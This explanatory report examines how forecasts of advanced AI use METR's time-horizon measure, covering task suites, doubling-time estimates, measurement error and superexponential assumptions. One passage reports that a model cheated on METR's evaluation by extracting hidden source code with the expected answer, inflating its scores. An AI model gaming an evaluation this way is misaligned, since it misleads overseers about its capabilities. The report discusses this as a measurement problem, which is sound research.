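# Which assumptions drive AI forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can complete

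## What do these forecasts extrapolate, and what must they assume?

Time-horizon forecasts estimate when AI will reach an advanced capability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company, by extending a trend in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs and edit files. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

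A forecaster who accepts such a trend can estimate when AI will reach a given capability by deciding what horizon would be long enough for it and calculating when the trend gets there. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this in support of *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027. The resulting date depends on several assumptions that the trend does not determine, and reasonable choices for these put it anywhere from the late 2020s to the middle of the century.

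### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

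Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then did the tasks while being timed. METR collected more than 800 attempts and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. A single very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For every model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success p to the logarithm of the task's length t:

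p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit supplies two numbers per model, h and β. When a task's length equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the other common measure:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 4 is the odds of success at an 80% success rate, or four successes for every failure. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. The models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. This means success declines gradually as tasks get longer. Agents fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter.

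The fivefold ratio is an average over models of that period, and newer models can differ from it. In a March note on its own modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at only a little over one hour. Part of that gap arises because Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening along its whole length. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though the change only turned failures into successes.

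A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people with little prior context on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's own code, so a two-hour task in the suite is closer to two hours of a new hire's time than of an experienced employee's. The figures are also for software work. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that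 horizons are 40 to 100 times lower on tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

The estimates are also imprecise. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. In January METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but few of them are long, and METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

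Errors in the human completion times affect the trend's doubling time less than they affect the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

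### What the forecasts try to date

A horizon is only a proxy. Forecasters want the date of some milestone inside an AI company, and the milestone has changed over time.

In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecast when AI would become a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task involved in an AI company's research. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Coding here means implementing experiments, not deciding which ones to run.

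In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this with a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which can take over the work of a company's entire coding staff but need not be 30 times faster. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

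The superhuman AI researcher comes later and must also match the best human researchers in what the group calls research taste (skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 all of them expected this milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The time horizon affects the forecast date only indirectly, because in the AI Futures Model it helps set the date of the automated coder, and improvements in research taste drive most of the progress after that.

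### From a horizon to a date

If every doubling takes the same time, the calculation fits on one line:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required horizon to the present one. Lifland and Jurkovic started in March 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used 4.5 months as their central doubling time. Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was 10 years of working time, which at their 2,000 hours a year is 1.2 million minutes. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take about 73 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in spring 2031.

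Errors in the starting point have little effect on this formula's result. If the present horizon were wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 and the required horizon stayed the same, the count would change by 1.2 doublings, or a little over five months. A more serious weakness is how far the formula extrapolates. The longest tasks in METR's suite take about 30 hours, which is about seven doublings from 15 minutes. The other nine doublings cover task lengths at which nobody has timed a human or tested a model.

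The formula also assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount, which is not quite true even inside the measured range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the relation was close to linear. For a forecast that starts at 15 minutes, the flat part covers only the first doubling, so the finding complicates the record of past progress more than it undermines the extrapolation.

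### Plain extrapolation and simulation

For METR's own forecast, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against each model's release date and extended it to one month of work (167 hours). They chose a month partly because new employees begin to produce value around then. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounts for noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. It does not account for changes in the trend or doubts about whether results on test tasks carry over to real work, which the researchers considered the source of most of their uncertainty. They also did not equate a one-month horizon with the automation of coding.

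The AI Futures Project does name a milestone, and its simulations let the pace of progress vary on the way there. The time-horizon-extension model of April 2025 used these inputs:

| Input | Central value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Required horizon, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Required horizon, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
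| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to meet the speed and cost conditions | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The model first calculates how long the doublings would take at the current pace of research. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times stay constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more. The model then adds the time needed to meet the speed and cost requirements, shortens the total to account for AI's growing help with research, and subtracts the internal lead, because the milestone is reached once a company has the system in-house. A companion model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI masters a particular set of research-engineering tasks and adds the time needed to overcome the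 remaining obstacles to real-world work.

Because most inputs are ranges, the forecasters used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws one value at random from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the runs. Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027 and an interval from October 2025 to 2039. Such an interval reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. Lifland used judgement to account for that possibility, giving an overall median of 2030 and an interval reaching past 2050.

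August 2027 is more than three years earlier than the worked case's spring 2031, though both use Lifland's central values. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 retrospective helps explain the difference. With every input at its median, the April model gives September 2028 if doubling times stay constant and January 2027 if they shrink. At their central values, the speed and cost conditions add four months and the internal lead subtracts only 1.2, so together they make the date almost three months later. The move from 2031 to 2028 must therefore come from the allowance for AI-assisted research, which the group later concluded it had set too high.

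The AI Futures Model changed both the milestone and the measure of progress towards it. It relates the horizon to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. A company that trains with ten times as much computing power, on methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute thirtyfold. The model converts a required horizon into a required amount of effective compute, and the forecast date depends on how fast the company reaches that amount. This lets the model directly represent a shortage of chips or a burst of AI-assisted research, but it requires many more judgements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in METR's own alternative.

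### The assumptions that move the date

Five assumptions do most of the work in these forecasts.

- The doubling time multiplies every doubling still to come, so one extra month per doubling delays the worked case by 16 months.
- The doubling difficulty factor, d, is the ratio of the effort needed for one doubling to the effort needed for the previous one, and METR found that this parameter alone could move the AI Futures Model's automated coder from 2028 to 2049.
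- The required horizon enters only through its logarithm, but Lifland's range for it was so wide that its two ends lie almost 14 doublings apart, or more than five years at 4.5 months each.
- The research speedup multiplier says how many times faster AI software progress runs because of AI assistance, and as it rises the later doublings take less calendar time.
- Growth in inputs, chiefly computing power and research staff, has sustained the trend so far, and if it slows, each doubling takes longer unless something else makes up the difference.

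## How fast has the time horizon been doubling?

Published estimates of the doubling time range from less than three months to about seven. Most use METR's data and differ mainly in which models and tasks the analyst includes. As of October 2026, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, a little over four months.

### The estimates of 2025

Kwa and colleagues fitted their main trend to models released between 2019 and early 2025, from OpenAI's GPT-2, with a horizon of a few seconds at most, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. On this trend, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models gave a doubling time of about three and a half to four months and moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay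 on METR's later revision, notes that only six models supported the faster estimate. Kwa and colleagues were fairly confident only that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year.

They also found a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. The human times are estimates that leave out the time a programmer needs to get to know the code, which probably makes progress look faster than it is. Suppose getting to know the code takes 30 minutes, and two fixes then take 5 and 80 minutes. If the 30 minutes are left out, the second task is 16 times as long as the first, or four doublings. If they are included, the tasks take 35 and 110 minutes, which is less than two doublings. A model that progresses from the first task to the second has improved by the same amount either way, but leaving out the 30 minutes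 more than doubles the number of doublings counted.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split METR's data by calendar year and found a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2024 figure, about six months, is much longer than the three and a half to four months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 and early 2025 together. With so few leading models in each year, moving the boundary of the period by a few months can change the estimate by weeks. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but fell well short of the jump to eight-hour horizons that had seemed possible by that August.

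### Time Horizon 1.1 and the newest fits

METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

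The trend steepened because the new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall. Changing the tasks shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth, though the AI models themselves had not changed.

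METR then kept adding models to its results page. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the post-2023 doubling time at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of the software market that draws on METR's data, gives the same figure.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. That doubling time is about 110 days, which is inside the October interval, so the two newest estimates agree reasonably well, although they rest on different sets of tasks.

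Both describe work that a computer program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline on that task within a year, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those subjects suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, because answers can be checked automatically. Nobody has a comparable doubling time for choosing a research direction.

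### Why the start date matters so much

The estimated doubling time depends on which model the trend starts from, as a few horizons from Time Horizon 1.1 show. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, has a horizon of about 5 minutes, an increase of only half a doubling. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, which is six more doublings in 18 months. A line from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 93 days. Starting from GPT-4 instead adds more than a year in which the horizon barely grew, and the doubling time becomes 151 days. METR's fits use all the leading models of each period and give somewhat shorter doubling times of 89 and 131 days, which differ for the same reason.

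Part of the faster growth after GPT-4o may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian and a co-author found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, and the leading models crossed most of that range in 2024 and early 2025. The doubling time was 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite, and more than two thirds of those doublings were below 30 minutes. It was 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, a range where difficulty rises more evenly with task length. This slower rate is close to the 3.6 months reported in November 2026 and suggests that the 89-day doubling time is too short to use for tasks of many hours.

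One reason to start the trend at a recent date is that AI companies now train models differently than they did in 2020, so the older points reflect methods that no longer set the pace. But a change in methods can also produce a one-off gain, which is a reason to use a longer record. *METR Time Horizons* treats reinforcement learning as this kind of change. Companies could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, and the paper expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once it is a large part. The November estimate does not show that slowdown, so a doubling time near four months is better supported than seven for a forecast that starts today, at least for the next few doublings. A single average cannot show whether the recent speedup is the start of superexponential growth.

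### What the doubling time does to a forecast

If the doubling time is constant, changing it by a third changes the wait until the milestone by a third. In the worked case based on Lifland and Jurkovic's central values, the time horizon must double 16.3 times from March 2025 to reach the superhuman coder milestone. The table shows when that would happen under different estimates of the doubling time, leaving out AI-assisted research and the other adjustments in their model. The estimates are for 50% horizons, but METR finds 80% horizons follow a very similar trend.

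| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3× | autumn 2034 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | late 2033 |
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | mid-2032 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | early 2031 |
| METR's fit as of October 2026, since 2023 | 129 days | 7.1× | end of 2030 |
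| November 2026 update, as reported | 3.6 months | 10× | early 2030 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17× | spring 2029 |

The dates span more than five years, although only the doubling time differs. Statistical uncertainty within a single fit also affects the date, and the October interval of 104 to 158 days gives dates from late 2029 to spring 2032.

The assumed doubling time affects a forecast less when the required horizon is one month than when it is several years. Growing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. That is about 52 months if each doubling takes seven months and 30 months if each takes four, a difference of less than two years.

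### How much measurement error moves the date

Kwa and colleagues tested how much noise in their data could shift the date when AI is forecast to complete month-long tasks. For each source of noise they examined, they randomly perturbed the data 10,000 times, for example by varying which tasks and models they included or by adding random errors to the human completion times. Each time, they recalculated the trend and recorded when it reached one month of work (167 hours). The spread of these dates shows how much each source of noise matters.

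The date did not depend heavily on any particular task or model. One of the paper's main authors writes in a later METR note that random errors in the human times had minimal impact in this analysis, and that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. On a line drawn only from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that difference would change the doubling time from 5.6 months to 7 months, but METR's actual fit includes many models in between, which reduce the effect.

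Kwa and colleagues also argued that even a tenfold error in all the measurements would change the arrival date by only about two years. Such an error matters less if horizons double faster. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, which would take 23 months at seven months per doubling, consistent with their estimate, but 13 months at four months per doubling.

This reassurance covers only errors that affect short and long tasks equally. An error that grows with task length changes the slope, so it moves the date more the further the forecast extends. According to the note for METR, even such an error would not affect the doubling time much, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. That range is about 13 doublings, and overestimating the longest tasks twofold adds only one. A fit to recent models covers a narrower range, so the same error matters more. Suppose one model completes tasks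 that appear to be 100 times as long as another's, but METR has overestimated the long ones and the true ratio is 50. The models are then 5.6 doublings apart instead of 6.6, so the doubling time is 18% longer than it appears. Over the 16.3 doublings of the worked case, at 129 days each, that adds about a year.

Randomly perturbing the data cannot reveal such an error, because every perturbed dataset contains the same mistaken lengths. The error is plausible because METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and relies on estimates for the rest. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort how much progress seems to have accelerated in 2025.

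The bias could also run in the opposite direction. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger programmers may have attempted the harder tasks. Their times would then be shorter than a typical professional's, making recent models' horizons too low and the doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The reanalysis did account for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its task lengths, and this raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size for every model equals about half a doubling, or two months of growth.

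### The measurement ceiling

Measuring a model's horizon requires some tasks that it usually completes and some that it usually fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks in the suite, the data put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. Time Horizon 1.1 added more long tasks, which lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But by February, METR (2026) was describing even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

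Saturation made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model a 12-hour horizon, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. In January Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026. By early March that forecast seemed much too low, but the benchmark could no longer measure by how much.

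Cheating also complicates measurement of the longest time horizons. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert. If newer models cheat more often, undetected cheating makes the trend look steeper than it is.

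The trend fits exclude horizons above 16 hours because METR considers those measurements unreliable. This is sensible for any single model, but the models above that ceiling are the ones that improved most, so a fit without them would tend to miss a recent acceleration. METR's results page also had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when METR last updated it. The 129-day figure therefore mostly measures progress up to early 2026, and the November suite is the first direct evidence on longer horizons.

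### Inferring longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Before the November update, some analysts worked around the ceiling with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI builds this index by combining results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, using statistical methods that test designers developed to compare people who have sat different exams. The combined score has no natural unit, so an analyst who wants a horizon has to convert it. The usual approach is to take models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon h, and fit a line:

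ln h = a + b × ECI

A new model's score then gives an estimated horizon, even if METR's suite has no tasks that long. If leading models gain g points a month, the estimated horizon doubles every ln 2 / (b × g) months.

The conversion adds error. Models with the same score can have different horizons, because the index covers much more than software. The slope b is also uncertain, and an error in it has a larger effect the further a model is from the measured models. For example, if the conversion puts a model three doublings above 16 hours, its estimated horizon is 128 hours. If the true slope is a sixth lower, the model is only two and a half doublings above 16 hours, and its horizon is about 90 hours.

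The same slope also may not apply beyond the measured range. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. One point on the index might correspond to a 20% longer horizon at one level and a 50% longer one at another. If the slope is held fixed, any change in how fast the index rises also changes the inferred doubling time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have gained on the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. That roughly halves the inferred doubling time, even without tests of the models on longer tasks.

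The November results allow a rough check of the conversion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. In the 2025 paper, 50% horizons were four to six times longer than 80% horizons, so this corresponds to roughly 107 to 160 hours at 50%, or about three to four working weeks. The directly measured figure reported in November was about one working week. The conversion therefore seems too high by one and a half to two doublings, or five to seven months of progress at the reported rate. Some of the difference could come from comparing different models or from the new tasks.

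Naam's objection concerns a much larger gap. The converted horizon is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam converts the scores of the same models that the companies measured, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. A conversion error of a few doublings could explain only part of the remaining gap. The rest probably reflects the difference between self-contained benchmark tasks and the work employees assign, so it matters more for how long a horizon a forecaster should require than for how fast horizons have been doubling.

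## What happens to the date if each doubling is easier than the last?

The dates so far assume that every doubling takes as long as the one before. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the worked case based on Lifland and Jurkovic's central values reaches the superhuman coder in spring 2028, three years earlier. If each takes 10% more time, the milestone moves to 2039.

### The formula and its limit

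Let T be the first doubling time and d the doubling difficulty factor. Counting effort in months for now, the first doubling takes T, the second dT, the third d²T, and so on. The total for n doublings is

total = T + dT + d²T + … + d^(n−1) × T

Multiplying this total by d gives nearly the same list, running from dT to d^n × T. Subtracting the new list from the original cancels every term they share and leaves T − d^n × T, so

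total = T(1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

When d = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but every term equals T, so the total is nT, as in the plain extrapolation.

If d is below 1, d^n approaches zero as the number of doublings n increases, so the total time stays below T / (1 − d). With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, that limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings happen within those 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028.

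In these forecasts, a task's length is the time a human needs to complete it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, an AI has an infinite horizon if it can complete the tasks humans can do, at the stated success rate, however long those tasks take humans. There may still be harder problems that it cannot solve.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after t months, starting from H₀:

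H(t) = H₀ × (1 − (1 − d)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln d)

For a 15-minute start and d = 0.9, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6). After one year it is 115 minutes, compared with 95 minutes if doubling times stay constant. After two years it is 38 hours, compared with 10 hours, and after three it is almost five working years, compared with 64 hours. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first because, as METR noted in January 2026, the error bars on a single model's horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. By the time the curves separate clearly, the faster one is close to the 45-month point at which the formula gives an infinite horizon.

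### What each value of d does to the date

The table applies the formula to the worked case of 16.3 doublings from March 2025, with the first taking 4.5 months. It leaves out AI-assisted research and the other adjustments in the published models.

| d | Time for 16.3 doublings | Superhuman coder | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37 months | spring 2028 | after 45 months |
| 0.92 | 42 months | autumn 2028 | after 56 months |
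| 0.95 | 51 months | mid-2029 | after 90 months |
| 1 | 73 months | spring 2031 | never |
| 1.05 | 109 months | spring 2034 | never |
| 1.1 | 168 months | spring 2039 | never |

Lowering d from 1 to 0.9 makes the date 36 months earlier, but raising it to 1.1 makes it 95 months later. A forecaster who is unsure whether doublings get easier or harder should therefore give the forecast a much longer tail on the late side than on the early side.

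Small values of d also make the last doublings very quick. When d is 0.9, the sixteenth doubling takes about four weeks, so raising the required horizon any amount beyond ten years delays the date by at most eight months.

The first doubling time, T, still matters because the total is proportional to it. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. With d at 0.92, that change alone reduces the limit from 69 months to 50.

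If doublings are already getting easier, the average over recent years overstates how long the next one will take, so using it for T makes T too high. Suppose the last four doublings averaged 4.5 months and d is 0.9. The next doubling should then take about 3.4 months, and the limit falls from 45 months to 34. A straight-line fit assumes that the doubling time was constant, so a forecaster who takes T from one and then sets d below 1 is combining two different assumptions about the past.

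The infinite horizon comes from holding d constant, not just from each doubling being easier than the last. Suppose the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.5/1.1, 4.5/1.2, 4.5/1.3 and so on. The second doubling is almost as short as it would be with d at 0.9. But the percentage reduction shrinks with each doubling, and the total time grows without limit, so the horizon never becomes infinite. It reaches ten years after 45 months, compared with 37 months when d stays at 0.9.

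The AI Futures Project says it is still highly uncertain about the right form. Its forecasters tried other functions but kept the constant factor because they found no better option that was similarly simple. For their newer model, they chose a median d of 0.92.

### From calendar time to effective compute

That newer model, the AI Futures Model, applies d to effective compute instead of calendar time. The first doubling requires τ orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of effective compute, the second requires dτ, and the third d²τ, so the horizon becomes infinite after τ / (1 − d) orders of magnitude. The algebra is unchanged, but the result is now an increase in effective compute instead of a length of time.

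METR's simpler model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency is now improving fivefold a year, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. Over 4.5 months it grows about 2.6-fold, which is therefore the increase required for the first doubling. If d is 1, every later doubling requires another 2.6-fold increase, and a ten-year horizon requires about 6.4 million times today's effective compute. If d is 0.92, the second doubling requires a 2.4-fold increase and later doublings require smaller ones. A ten-year horizon then requires about 7,600 times today's effective compute, and an infinite horizon about 170,000 times.

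If effective compute grows at a steady 13-fold a year, these amounts correspond to the 73, 42 and 56 months in the table. If each 2.6-fold increase took twice as long, all three waits would double.

At d = 0.92, a doubling needs only about half as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as one eight doublings earlier. If growth in effective compute slowed by half over the same period, the calendar doubling time would end where it began, and METR's chart would look exponential even though doublings had become much easier. Conversely, if AI assistance speeds up research, calendar doublings get shorter even when d is exactly 1. Neither a straight line nor an upward bend on the chart is therefore enough to establish whether d is 1 or lower.

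### How the AI 2027 forecast used it

The April 2025 model assigned each simulated future a d of 0.9, 1 or 1.1 rather than estimating d. Lifland and Jurkovic differed only in the odds they used. Lifland gave 0.9 and 1 a 45% chance each, while Jurkovic gave 0.9 a 40% chance and 1 a 50% chance.

With Lifland's other inputs at their central values, those three cases take 37, 73 and 168 months. Because these are the only possible outcomes in this simplified version, the median is 73 months if the chance of easier doublings is below 50% and 37 months if it is above. The full simulation smooths the jump by varying the other inputs, but Lifland's estimate of 45% was still close to the point where a small change in that chance moves the median most. Lifland later wrote that the estimate should have been higher.

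A May 2025 update let doubling times start shrinking partway through a run, with a probability that rose as the time horizon lengthened. Previously, whether they shrank was set at the start of each run. After the update, only 25% of runs began with shrinking doubling times. The change moved the time-horizon-extension model's median five months later.

The date is later if doublings start getting easier later. Suppose doublings take a constant 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working week, then start to shrink by 10% each. The first 7.3 doublings take 33 months and the remaining nine take 27 or 28, for a total of about 60. That puts the superhuman coder in early 2030, closer to the constant case than to the case where doublings shrink from the beginning. Lifland later published a guess that substantial easing starts somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, so the delayed version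 is closer to Lifland's view than the original was.

The May update also replaced the fixed 10% reduction with a range, which moved the median by only one month. Despite this small shift, d can still matter, because a range that extends on both sides of the old value mostly widens the forecast rather than moving its median.

### Does the starting horizon matter?

In June 2025, a physicist who writes online as titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. One objection is that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, T / (1 − d), depends only on the first doubling time T and the difficulty factor d. If a forecaster changes the present horizon but keeps T and d the same, the date of the infinite horizon doesn't change.

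When each doubling is faster than the last, the forecast date depends strangely little on the starting horizon. In the worked case, lowering that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, adds almost 36 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, these add more than 13 years. If each takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9), they add less than eight months, because even an infinite number of doublings would finish within 45 months. An AI that could do essentially nothing at the start would therefore be automating coding before the end of 2028. When a reader reran the April simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half the runs did not have shrinking doublings.

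The AI Futures Project accepts the algebra but objects to lowering the present horizon without also lengthening the present doubling time. It argues that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Lowering the horizon should therefore shift the whole curve to the right, so that when the weaker AI reaches a 15-minute horizon, its doubling time matches the one observed at 15 minutes today.

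The project's example uses a horizon of one millisecond and a doubling time of five months at 15 minutes. The two horizons are 19.8 doublings apart. If d is 0.9, the doubling time at one millisecond is 5 / 0.9^19.8, or about 40 months, and reaching 15 minutes takes 29 years. With constant five-month doublings, it would take a little over eight years. Once the curve shifts, a lower starting point delays a superexponential forecast far more than an exponential one.

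The reply succeeds as a defence of the idea that doublings get easier. If the doubling time depends on capability, it is inconsistent to assume that AI is billions of times weaker and still keep its doubling time at 4.5 months. In the May update to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland had already made the related point that a much lower starting horizon should also lower the chance that doubling times have started to shrink. But the published model did not enforce either link. It took the horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs, so users had to know that changing one required changing the other.

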